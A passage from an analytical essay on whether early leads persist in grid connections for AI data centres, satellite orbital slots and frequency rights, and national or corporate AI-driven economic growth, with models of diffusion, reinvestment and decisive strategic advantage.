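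ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*), so the pause alone should matter little over several years. Under a permanent ban, newcomers could never get the connections that existing holders have. Some places have taken steps in that direction. Loudoun County in Virginia voted in September to pause new applications (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*), and the IEA notes that several jurisdictions have imposed moratoriums in recent years.

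### Whether an early claim lasts

A place in a grid connection queue usually belongs to a particular project at a particular site, so the natural way to sell the place is to sell the project. A rich latecomer can move up the queue by buying an early applicant's project, but the early applicant keeps the money. Auctions of grid capacity, which the IEA lists among its remedies, would give that money to the grid operator or the public instead.

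Projects can also lose their place in the queue. Those that don't answer the Texas audit's questions about their owners, finances, water use and effects on the community could be refused access to the grid, Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*. The IEA also favours stricter conditions for keeping capacity, so that operators can take it from projects unlikely to go ahead. Such rules stop speculators from holding unused connections, which helps latecomers who are ready to build but not those who still have to raise the money.

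A working connection is more durable than a place in the queue, but even the largest one doesn't keep its owner in the lead for long. Five months after Colossus 2 reached 946 megawatts, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) placed it second, behind Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which has about 1,037. The difference is within the margin of error, because Epoch expects about a fifth of its estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. Under existing plans, though, Colossus 2 should reach 1,531 megawatts in 2027, and four other sites should pass that by 2028, led by Microsoft's in Wisconsin with 2,263.

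AI work suits this kind of competition because a model can be trained in Wisconsin as well as in Memphis, while a warehouse that serves Memphis has fewer possible locations. However, very rich companies are backing all five of the largest planned sites, so these sites are better evidence that rich companies can catch up with each other than that small firms can catch up.

Competitors can also rent scarce physical positions. Anthropic began using xAI's Colossus 2 data center in June 2026, although the two companies compete. This gave Anthropic access to a site it could not have built in time, and the owner received the income.

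On-site generation is the other way to avoid the grid connection queue, but it is expensive because turbines break down. Suppose a data centre needs 1,000 megawatts and buys 100-megawatt turbines, each of which works 90% of the time, independently of the others. If it buys ten, all of them will work at once only 35% of the time. With thirteen, the data centre is short of full power for about twelve days a year, and with seventeen, for less than an hour. This is why the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* finds that reliable on-site gas power requires 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses.

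A developer may still find a gas plant worth paying for. Colossus 2 cost about $38 million per megawatt of IT power. If investors want 10% a year, each megawatt of finished but idle equipment costs them $3.8 million a year in lost returns. At $2 million per megawatt, with 50% extra capacity for reliability and Epoch's 40% for cooling and losses, a gas plant would cost $4.2 million per megawatt of IT power. Leaving fuel aside, the plant pays for itself if it gets the equipment running about thirteen months sooner. Like the second substation in the earlier example, it also limits how much anyone can charge for a quick connection.

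The limit applies only if the turbines arrive in time. Because turbines are in short supply, the IEA doubts that on-site generation is clearly faster for large projects. It expects on-site generation to supply data centres with only 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030.

It also favours large owners. A firm that needs only 100 megawatts would have to buy four of the same turbines, or four times its demand, to match the reliability of the larger data centre, whose seventeen turbines provide 1.7 times its demand. Smaller turbines would reduce the waste, but they tend to cost more per megawatt. Such a firm would probably do better renting space from somebody who already has a connection.

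## Orbital slots and radio frequencies

Governments agreed in the 1960s that no country may own any part of space, so nobody can buy an orbit. A written procedure now determines who may use which orbits and radio frequencies. A latecomer must therefore work within a rule that gives priority by date, instead of buying a position from its owner as it could with land on Earth. How much the rule matters depends on the orbit.

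### Why geostationary slots are scarce

A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator takes a day to circle the Earth, so it stays over one spot. A rooftop dish can point at it permanently, and one satellite can reach nearly a third of the globe. All these satellites share a single ring, called geostationary orbit, and a slot is a place on that ring.

The ring is about 265,000 kilometres long, so the satellites themselves have plenty of room. The limit comes from the dishes on the ground. A dish of diameter $D$ that receives waves of length $\lambda$ picks up signals from a patch of sky roughly

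$$\theta \approx \frac{70\,\lambda}{D}$$

degrees wide. At 12 gigahertz, a common frequency for satellite television, the wavelength is 2.5 centimetres, so a 60-centimetre dish covers about 3 degrees. On the ring, 3 degrees is 2,200 kilometres. If two satellites closer together than that broadcast to the same area on the same frequencies, the dish receives both at once. At that spacing the ring has room for about 120 of them.

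Satellites on different frequencies can sit side by side, so the rival good is the slot together with its frequencies. Better equipment would create more slots. For example, dishes 2.4 metres across would allow four times as many satellites, but millions of households would have to install one. Slots also differ in quality, since a satellite over the middle of the Pacific can't broadcast to Europe.

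### Low orbits have more room but more neighbours

Low Earth orbit extends from a few hundred to about 2,000 kilometres above the Earth. Satellites there move quickly across the sky, so an operator needs a constellation of hundreds or thousands to have one always overhead, and no single position matters much. According to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026), about 16,200 working satellites were in low orbit in July. If they were spread evenly over a sphere 550 kilometres up, each would have 37,000 square kilometres to itself, a square with sides of about 190 kilometres.

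But a satellite at that height crosses such a square in 25 seconds. If a million satellites shared the same sphere, each would cross its square in about three seconds.

Suppose one operator has 10,000 satellites in a band of altitudes and a newcomer adds 1,000. The number of satellites rises by only 10%, but the number of pairs that could collide rises by 21%, from about 50 million to 60.5 million. If the orbits are well mixed, about 91% of the close approaches for each of the newcomer's satellites involve the older constellation, while only 9% of those for each of the older operator's satellites involve the newcomer. The older operator can therefore plan most of its manoeuvres alone, but the newcomer needs a competitor's data for nearly all of its own.

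Constellations also interfere with each other's signals. Satellites of two operators sometimes line up as seen from a user's dish, and if both are using the same frequencies, one operator has to switch channels or serve that user from another satellite.

The number of satellites that low orbit can safely hold is disputed. *Challenges in Sustaining Space as a Resource* (Caster, Ely and Wilwerding, 2026) reports on a conference where panellists treated congestion as more a problem of poor data and weak governance than of physical space. They compared satellites to aircraft crossing the Atlantic, which could safely fly closer together once navigation and radio improved. Satellite operators mostly report their own satellites' positions, and the quality of these reports varies. If coordination fails badly enough, fragments from one collision could cause others and make an altitude unusable for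 everybody, in which case the contest would no longer be unit-sum.

### How an operator gets its place

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, runs the procedure for frequencies and the orbits that go with them. Companies can't apply to it directly and need a government to file for them. Karina (2024), in *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination*, sets out the main steps:

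1. The government sends the ITU a coordination request, which describes the planned orbits and frequencies.
2. The ITU has four months to check the request against its rules, work out whose systems it might disturb, and publish it.
3. Other governments have four months to comment or object.
4. The government negotiates with those affected until the systems can work without harmful interference.
5. Within seven years, the operator brings the frequencies into use with a working satellite, and the ITU records them in its Master International Frequency Register.

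Priority depends mainly on when the ITU receives a complete request. A government that files on 1 March has to take account of requests that arrived in February, and it can expect the same from anyone who files on 2 March. If negotiations with earlier filers fail, the newcomer can still get into the register by showing that it tried to reach agreement and undertaking to eliminate any harmful interference. An operator whose government files late can therefore still reach orbit, but it has to do most of the adapting.

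This procedure covers radio interference only. No international body hands out physical room in low orbit.

Until 2019, one working satellite was enough to secure the frequencies for a whole constellation. That year an ITU conference adopted further deployment deadlines, now in Resolution 35. According to ITU's *Non geostationary satellite systems*, an operator must deploy 10% of its constellation within two years after the seven-year period ends, 50% within five years and all of it within seven, which is nine, twelve and fourteen years after the original filing. An operator that falls short has to reduce its claim. For example, an operator with 5% of its satellites in orbit at the first deadline could keep a claim to about half of the constellation.

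India had told the conference that operators needed extra time, but not enough to block others. Fourteen years is rather long by that standard. The ITU's list of systems under Resolution 35 includes several that each planned 1,584 satellites and seem to have met the seven-year deadline with one satellite.

### Paper satellites

Filing is cheap compared with building satellites, so governments and companies file for far more than they expect to launch. People in the industry call the excess filings "paper satellites". According to Phenomenal World, a government may use them to keep an option open for a later space programme, and a company may use them to keep a competitor out of a good slot. A holder can also sell or lease its priority to someone with rockets and money who filed too late.

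The United States made such sales easier in 2003, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the country's satellites, dropped its ban on selling a bare satellite licence for profit. The FCC later explained that it did not want to keep licences from whoever could put them to the most valuable use soonest.

The best-known paper constellation belongs to Rwanda, which filed for 337,320 satellites on behalf of a start-up. *The LEO toll road*, an opinion essay in The Space Review, calls the outcome absurd and argues that the deadlines gave operators a new reason to launch satellites that don't work, just to keep their rights.

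Rwanda's filing shows that the strategy is easy to copy. A small country with no rockets can claim a third of a million satellites as easily as a large one, but it can't copy an earlier filing date. Once several parties have filed for more satellites than anyone can launch, the deadlines should gradually shift the advantage to those that can put satellites in orbit.

### Whether Starlink occupies low orbit

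The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 says that no nation may appropriate outer space, whether by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation", or in any other way. An ITU filing is compatible with this because it gives its holder no title to an orbital position, only a right against interference from later users. But that right can last for decades if the holder keeps replacing its satellites, and while it lasts it works much like ownership.

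SpaceX's internet service, Starlink, has made this a practical question. In July 2026 it had about two-thirds of the working satellites in low orbit, over 10,700 of 16,200. SpaceX also made an estimated 84% of the world's commercial launches in 2024 and 82% in 2025, so most of its competitors have access to far fewer rockets.

Phenomenal World calls this a new form of enclosure, after the fencing of common land, and cites a paper by Mia Bennett and Zachary Cudney whose title asks whether Starlink is occupying low Earth orbit. The magazine argues that early occupation creates advantages that are hard to reverse, and that SpaceX can also use its expertise to shape the rules. For example, in 2021 the FCC let the company move about 2,800 planned satellites from above 1,100 kilometres down to about 550, over competitors' objections. In March 2025 the FCC let SpaceX exceed the agency's power limits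 ninefold, although AT&T and Verizon had warned of interference.

These decisions are stronger evidence that SpaceX has influence than that it has used up the room in orbit. Having two-thirds of the satellites does not mean it takes up two-thirds of the room, and other operators can still get licences and launch into neighbouring altitudes. In January 2026 the FCC granted only part of SpaceX's request, allowing 7,500 more second-generation Starlink satellites, for a total of 15,000, and putting off a decision on the rest.

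On the other hand, a large constellation can get in the way of people who don't want to use its altitude. The agency NASA told the FCC that the density of the second-generation Starlink constellation could leave NASA with fewer launch opportunities, including for missions to other planets, which must launch within narrow windows. "Occupation" is probably too strong a word for this at 10,700 satellites, but it would be less of an exaggeration at ten or a hundred times as many.

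### Filings for a million satellites

Operators are now filing on that scale. At the end of 2025, China filed with the ITU for two constellations of 96,714 satellites each. It already had two broadband constellations under way, Guowang with nearly 13,000 planned satellites and Qianfan with more than 15,000.

In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the FCC for up to a million satellites to serve as data centres, which would run on sunlight and avoid the queues for electricity on the ground. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) opened the plan to comments a few days later. The FCC approved it on 25 November, rejecting petitions from Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that five of the nine companies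 known to be planning orbital data centres are American and need the FCC's permission, which only SpaceX has so far.

SpaceX calls the constellation Starmind. Its deadlines follow the same pattern as the ITU's, counted from the day of approval.

| Deadline | Years after approval | Satellites required |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 7 | 1 |
| November 2035 | 9 | 100,000 |
| November 2038 | 12 | 500,000 |
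| November 2040 | 14 | 1,000,000 |

SpaceX can therefore hold permission for a million satellites for seven years without launching any. It didn't have to post a bond that it would lose if it failed to build them. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, attributes this to new FCC rules that exempt systems like this one. In July the FCC (2026) also adopted faster processing and simpler tests for approval. These changes make a large claim easier to obtain and cheaper to hold.

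However, the licence gives SpaceX less than the number suggests. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* explains that the satellites will communicate mainly by laser and may use their radio frequencies only for backup and emergencies. SpaceX can't claim protection from other operators' interference, and it must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference. So Starmind doesn't lower anyone else's priority for radio frequencies. The FCC also accepted the plan for avoiding debris only for satellites below 600 kilometres, but SpaceX wants to put nearly all of them higher.

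Canales doubts that Starmind will grow beyond a pilot fleet. Canales used to work at Viasat, whose petition the FCC denied, but the launch numbers support this doubt. The authorities have approved or cleared about 145 launches a year of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. If SpaceX flew all of them from now on, each would have to carry 77 data-centre satellites to meet the 2035 deadline and nearly 500 to meet the 2040 deadline. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across. SpaceX says its longer-term goal would take thousands of launches a year.

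Even a partial build-out might make low orbit more like geostationary orbit. Data centres do best in orbits that follow the line between day and night, where they get sunlight almost all the time. Each altitude has one best ring, which is about 44,000 kilometres long at 700 kilometres up. With satellites 10 kilometres apart along each ring and rings 2 kilometres apart in altitude, the range from 500 to 1,000 kilometres would hold about 1.1 million satellites. One company's million satellites would nearly fill that range. Orbits slightly off the line get almost as much sun, so the real capacity is larger, but the best positions would no longer be plentiful.

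### First come, first served or a share for everyone

The ITU still defends first come, first served for most frequencies. It argues that operators request positions as real needs arise, so the gaps in an orbit fill efficiently. The rule rewards operators who are ready to build, and customers get service sooner than they would if a slot were kept empty for someone who might need it in twenty years. The ITU adds that this works only if filings cover genuine requirements, and filings for paper satellites do not.

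The opposite approach is to reserve positions in advance. As geostationary orbit filled up, poorer countries worried that nothing would be left by the time they could afford a satellite. ITU members responded with plans that reserve a specific geostationary position and some spectrum for every country to use whenever it is ready. The plans cover a considerable part of the frequencies for space communications.

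These allotments work like the reserved sites in the earlier example. A country that waits thirty years to launch its first satellite still has its position, but it may not be a good one, because a slot for national coverage earns much less than one that can serve a whole continent.

Low orbits have no such plan, and one would be hard to write. A low-orbit constellation passes over nearly every country, so dividing the satellites by nationality would give most countries too few to provide continuous service. Reserving some of the spectrum would be more practical. The ITU is studying equitable access to certain satellite frequencies before its next conference, in Shanghai in 2027.

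As a compromise for low orbits, the FCC invites everyone who wants a band of frequencies to apply in the same round. Filing a few weeks before another applicant in that round gives no advantage. Newer rules also let later constellations reduce an older one's service by up to 3%. Neither rule gives a company founded after the round has closed equal standing with the older operators.

### What a latecomer with the same rockets could get

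A latecomer with equal technology doesn't get an equal position in geostationary orbit. If an operator already serves Europe from a good slot, a perfect copy of its satellite has to go somewhere else or use other frequencies. The latecomer can buy the existing operator's rights, or work with a country that has an unused allotment.

Low orbit is much more forgiving, because satellites there wear out. They typically last about five years. If an operator launches $r$ satellites a year and each lasts $T$ years, it ends up with

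$$N = rT$$

in orbit. To keep 10,700 satellites flying, Starlink has to launch about 2,140 a year. A latecomer that matched this rate would also have 10,700 after five years. If SpaceX launched faster, the latecomer would have to do the same, but the satellites that make up Starlink's present lead would all be gone by then. The early owner in the example of the 1,000 sites, by contrast, never had to replace any of its 31.

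Priority for frequencies doesn't expire in the same way, because replacement satellites can keep the original priority date. Suppose the two constellations interfere with each other 10% of the time. With equal rights, they could split the loss and each give up 5% of their capacity. If the latecomer has to give way every time, it loses 10% and the older operator loses nothing. This handicap lasts, but it is modest compared with having a tenth as many rockets.

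Amazon is the closest thing to a real test. It has the money and engineers for a constellation of 3,232 satellites, and it builds them much faster than it can launch them. It was supposed to have half of them in orbit by 30 July 2026. The FCC waived that deadline in June over SpaceX's objection, but took away Amazon's spectrum priority until March 2028, according to *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (Stan, 2026). In November the Vulcan rocket, which was supposed to carry nearly half of the constellation, failed and went out of service. Amazon has also booked launches on SpaceX's Falcon 9, so it depends on its main competitor for some of its launches.

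Amazon is behind mostly because it doesn't have SpaceX's rockets, and it lost priority as a result. Competitors can learn to build such rockets, just as they can learn to build the machines in a chip factory. Starlink's lead in satellites should therefore last about as long as SpaceX's lead in launching them, plus the five years it takes the old satellites to wear out. The lead could last longer for orbital data centres, because if one company fills the sunniest rings and keeps replacing its satellites, a latecomer with equally good rockets can use only the orbits that are left.

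## A country with an early lead in AI

SpaceX's lead in satellites should fade once other companies can build equally good rockets. A country's lead in AI might last longer, because AI can make the country richer, and a richer country can buy more chips and factories to run more AI. If this loop is strong enough, the leader could pull away even from countries that copy everything it invents.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is an essay on how such a loop might let one country produce more than 99% of the world's output without fighting anyone. Sytsma models the loop in more detail, with separate terms for technology, which rivals can copy, and hardware, which they have to build.

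### Growth that speeds up with size

Economies have recently grown at fairly steady rates. If two countries both grow by 3% a year, the ratio between their outputs never changes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do both mental and physical work, might change this. A country could spend its output on AI workers and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more workers. Forethought therefore expects growth to accelerate, though it acknowledges that most economists don't. It illustrates the idea with the equation

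$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t},$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's output at the start, $Y(t)$ is its output after $t$ years and $k$ is a constant. At any moment the country grows at the rate $kY$, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table shows a leader that starts at 2 and a rival that starts at 1, with $k = 0.01$.

| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
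| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 50, so it must stop being realistic before then. That same year, the rival's output reaches 2, the level at which the leader began. The rival is following the leader's path exactly, 50 years late. Its copy of the plan works as well as the original, but a fixed delay leaves it further and further behind in output as growth speeds up.

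Forethought thinks one country could produce nearly everything only if output eventually doubled every couple of years. At 3% growth, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If the leader keeps that 14-year lead until both economies are doubling every two years, it will be seven doublings ahead, and its economy will be 128 times as large as its rival's.

This problem also arose with the two owners who earned in proportion to the square of their holdings. Every country's growth follows the same equation, but the game isn't symmetric, because each dollar of output adds more growth in a larger economy.

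### Why the leader needs more than half

Countries trade, so the relevant size may be that of a whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the rest of the world were divided into three economies of the same size and all four grew separately, each would keep its 25%. But if the other three traded so closely that they grew as one economy, that economy would start out three times as large as the United States. With an American output of 1 and the same $k$, the American share would fall below 5% in 30 years. Taylor's majority protected itself in a similar way, by forming groups as large as the AI's.

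A country can therefore outgrow the others only if it first gets more than half of world output. Forethought considers this plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold around the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The comparison is generous because Britain's share rose from about 1% to about 8%, so it had far more room to grow. The United States and its allies together already produce just over half of world output, so a bloc is more likely than a single country to pass the threshold.

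But no country can make everything it needs. An American government that cut off trade would lose access to Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Forethought replies that if a sudden break cut every country's output by two-thirds, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. With output doubling every year, every country would recover in about 19 months. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or get better terms by threatening to withdraw.

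This reply depends on both sides losing the same fraction of their output. If a leader with 60% of total output loses two-thirds of its own and the others lose only a third, the leader ends up with 43% of what remains, and the others are on course to outgrow it.

Another objection is that members of a winning bloc could later be outgrown themselves. Suppose 51 of 100 equally rich people form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Forethought thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country has less to fear because its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. Members might also use AI to make binding promises, or accept the risk.

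### Blocking the spread of technology

Forethought finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Other countries can copy discoveries that the leader has to make for itself, which is partly how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Rivals can learn from announcements, as DeepSeek did from o1, or buy a robot and take it apart.

To keep its AI from building up industry in other countries, the leader's government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. AI would give the United States abundant cheap mental work, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. American companies could earn a great deal by having their AI direct German workers to build robots in German factories. If several American companies competed, the German factory owners might keep most of the gains. An AI company with no competitors could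 charge much more, but the robots, and the next generation they built, would still be in Germany.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a country or bloc with over half of world output could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. It thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. In both cases, the leader would deliberately give up some income to get a larger share of a smaller total.

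### Could one company do it?

A company would find it easier than a country to refuse sales that help its competitors. Forethought imagines a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. Before a competitor catches up, the company has to acquire more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world has. The world's physical capital is worth about $400 trillion, so even spending $1 trillion a year would not buy enough in time.

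The company would have to own capital that reproduces itself, such as robots that build more robots. If it starts with $1 trillion of this capital and the amount doubles every month for nine months, it ends with

$$\$1\text{ trillion} \times 2^9 = \$512\text{ trillion}.$$

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If the doubling time were two months, the company would have only $23 trillion after nine months. Forethought estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, which would leave the company with $1.7 trillion in the same nine months. It thought the company would probably fail.

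Forethought later revised the calculation so that the nine months begin after a burst of software progress, which might first take the company's AI well beyond AGI. Forethought now considers the scenario more plausible than it did, because better AI could design robots that reproduce faster. But the company would still need help from firms such as ASML, which could ask for a large part of the profits or wait a few months for a second AI company to make a better offer.

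### Copying when AIs do the research

The case for diffusion assumes that copying keeps up with research, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that it might not. If AI sped up progress ten to a hundred times, people would still leak and steal secrets at about the speed they do now. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs took blueprints and expertise abroad. However, a single AI project has far fewer leaks to stop than a whole economy.

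Some critics of the Forethought essay argue that once AIs do the research, no human knows the secrets, so nobody can gossip about them or take them to a new employer. The leader's AIs may also be very good at keeping hackers out.

Spying may well decline, but most technology probably spreads through products and publications, and AI should speed up copying as well as invention. Suppose competitors normally need a year to copy a product, and AI makes the leader's research 100 times as fast. If copying still takes a year, the leader makes a century of ordinary progress in the meantime. But if copying also becomes 100 times as fast, it takes less than four days, and the leader makes only a year of ordinary progress in that time.

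The disagreement is mostly about how good the copiers' AI is. Rivals with AI nearly as good as the leader's would probably copy inventions nearly as fast as the leader made them, whereas human engineers or much weaker AIs would fall behind. If AI improves itself very quickly, even a six-month lead could leave everyone else with much weaker AIs for a while. Software progress would eventually slow, and rivals would then get AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots took years to multiply, rivals would still have time to catch up, but if they took months, the leader might own most of them by then.

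In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later explained that the 2019 argument made the mistake of confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. (DSA is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for somebody to take over the world.) A leader with 20 secret ideas is two years ahead of a rival that gains 10 ideas a year. If faster public research lets the rival gain 100 a year, the same 20 ideas give the leader a lead of about ten weeks.

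A leader therefore stays years ahead only if it makes much of the progress itself and keeps it secret. The review's guess is that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a rapid advance lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead. No company is likely to do 30% of research across the world economy, but one might do 30% of the research that matters most for AI.

### Separate gaps in technology and hardware

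Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, with four gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in the quality of their AI, and the deployment gap is the difference in how widely they use it. The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and power supplies that run the AI, and the capital gap is the difference in ordinary buildings and machines. Together these determine the gap in income per person.

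Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. An advantage of 1.5 to 1, for example, becomes 2.25 to 1.

Once the initial head start is over and while hardware is plentiful, the technology gap $x$ and the deployment gap $z$ change each year by

$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot{z} = \lambda_z z + \rho x.$$

If $\lambda_x$ is negative, copying shrinks the technology gap. If it is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster, and the gap feeds itself. This self-feeding progress is what people usually call an intelligence explosion. A negative $\lambda_z$ means that followers catch up in using AI. The number $\beta$ measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, and $\rho$ measures how much better technology encourages wider use. The lead shrinks if

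$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z < 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda_x\lambda_z > \beta\rho.$$

For example, suppose $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are both −0.2 and the gaps in technology and deployment start out equal. Both gaps shrink by 10% a year if $\beta$ and $\rho$ are 0.1, and grow by 10% a year if they are 0.3. The follower copies equally quickly in both cases, but in the second the leader learns more from use than the follower can copy.

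When hardware is scarce, neither country can use more AI than its chips and power supply allow. The leader's income then matters more, because it pays for hardware. Let $\mu$ be the strength of this reinvestment and let $\lambda_h$ be the rate at which a hardware lead changes on its own, which is negative if rivals can build their own factories and data centres. If ordinary capital adjusts quickly, the lead shrinks only if

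$$\lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu) > \beta\mu,$$

provided that $\lambda_x + \lambda_h + \mu$ is negative. Take $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_h$ at −0.2 and $\beta$ at 0.5. With $\mu = 0.02$, roughly equivalent to an extra 2% of national income a year going into AI infrastructure, the left side is 0.036 and the right side is 0.01, so the follower catches up. With $\mu = 0.1$, the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.05, so the lead grows. Scarce hardware slows the leader down, but it also protects a leader that can afford to keep buying more.

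Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether hardware is scarce and how quickly investors put money into ordinary capital.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts quickly** | The lead grows if learning from use outpaces copying | The lead grows if reinvestment relaxes the hardware limit fast enough |
| **Capital adjusts slowly** | The same condition applies, but the income gap takes longer to open | Income, hardware and technology can still reinforce one another, with delays |

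### What the simulations found

Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma used a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing them at random for each of 4,000 runs. Each run covered 20 years. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts. "Dominance" means that the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the lead was still growing.

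| Head start | Capital | Lead shrinks | Lead grows without dominance | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Adjusts quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Adjusts slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Adjusts quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Adjusts slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The length of the head start hardly changed how often the follower caught up. It mainly affected how far ahead the leader got when the follower failed to catch up. Across all head starts, just over half the runs (2,024) ended in dominance. In runs where the lead grew without reaching dominance, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

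These shares depend heavily on the ranges that Sytsma chose. The simulation drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 2,500 runs, or five in eight, had a positive $\lambda_x$, which represents some degree of intelligence explosion. With the other ranges Sytsma used, a positive $\lambda_x$ is enough to make the lead grow. Dominance occurred in 1,942 of the runs with a positive $\lambda_x$ and in 82, or about 5%, of the other 1,500 or so. The follower was catching up in more than half of those other runs.

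The upper limit of 0.50 depends on a guess about copying. Sytsma assumed that automated research makes AI software improve four times as fast, that half of the improvement matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of its speed-up after others imitate it. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the limit would be about 0.1, and only about a quarter of the runs would include an intelligence explosion. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that dominance is likely, but better evidence that it is possible without an intelligence explosion, though only under fairly unusual conditions.

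Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80 of the 82 cases without an intelligence explosion, and learning from use accounted for the other two. A leader that relies on learning soon needs more hardware than it has, so reinvestment takes over. According to Sytsma's summary, the median time to dominance was about 14.5 years without an intelligence explosion, compared with 10 years with one.

### Early and late responses

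Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower tries to slow the leader's research and restrict its access to chips and supply chains. Under "ecosystem containment", it limits the leader's sales in other countries, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented dominance in runs that would otherwise have ended in it.

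| Follower's policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Denial works well against reinvestment because it interrupts the loop in several places. It is much less effective against an intelligence explosion, where a technology gap causes itself to widen further. Starting denial earlier helps, but even then strong denial prevented dominance in only about a quarter of the intelligence-explosion runs.

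Sytsma's conclusion that weaker early action works better than stronger late action seems too general. Without an intelligence explosion, strong denial worked almost equally well over a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial, though these figures come from only about 80 runs. A follower facing a leader that reinvests heavily may therefore have time to prepare a strong response, but one facing an intelligence explosion probably doesn't.

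The model also leaves out third countries and alliances, although Forethought's objection about trade shows how much these could matter. It assumes reliable AI that can replace all human labour, and it keeps $\lambda_x$ constant however large the gap becomes. If large gaps made copying easier, a lead that grows without limit in the model would instead settle at a large but finite size. Income is also an imperfect measure of influence. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but Russia's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dictating to it.

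### How fast copying has to be

For Forethought, diffusion decides whether the leader wins. In Sytsma's model, a lead can grow even while technology diffuses, as it does in the worked example above with $\mu = 0.1$, so the speed of copying matters. When reinvestment is weaker than the natural erosion of a hardware lead, we can rearrange the condition for scarce hardware to find the copying speed a follower needs:

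$$|\lambda_x| > \frac{\beta\mu}{|\lambda_h| - \mu}.$$

In that example the required rate is 0.5 a year, which means the technology gap would have to halve in about 17 months if nothing else affected it. The fastest copying in Sytsma's simulation takes 28 months to halve the gap, so with these values for learning and hardware, no follower in the simulation could have caught up.

Sytsma based the range for copying on studies of how quickly ordinary research loses its value. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes much faster copying in its model of how two rival powers might agree to pause AI development. In that model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Diffusion closes nearly 11% of the remaining gap each month, so the gap would halve in six and a half months even if the follower did no research of its own. At that speed, reinvestment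 would not keep the leader ahead in the example above.

Gan's figure isn't a measurement either. It follows from assuming that the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped completely. But the figure seems closer to the truth than Sytsma's for AI software, because the best open-weight models trail by only three to ten months. Sytsma's slower range may suit chipmaking, where Huawei is still three to four years behind Nvidia.

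Hardware also affects how quickly a follower can catch up by copying. Gan's follower takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag because, as it gets closer, it has less left to copy and must rely more on its own research. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

If the follower in Sytsma's model copies the leader's technology instantly, the technology gap is always zero and the hardware gap grows at the rate $\lambda_h + \mu$. In the simulation, hardware leads erode by at least about 10% a year and reinvestment adds at most 10%, so the gap almost always shrinks. Accumulated hardware keeps the leader ahead only if it also produces better technology that others are slow to copy.

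This depends on competitors being able to build their own hardware. A lead in something they can't reproduce, such as the best power sites, might erode by only 2% a year. With reinvestment adding 5%, that lead would grow by 3% a year even if every country had identical technology.

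## Sunlight and raw materials beyond Earth

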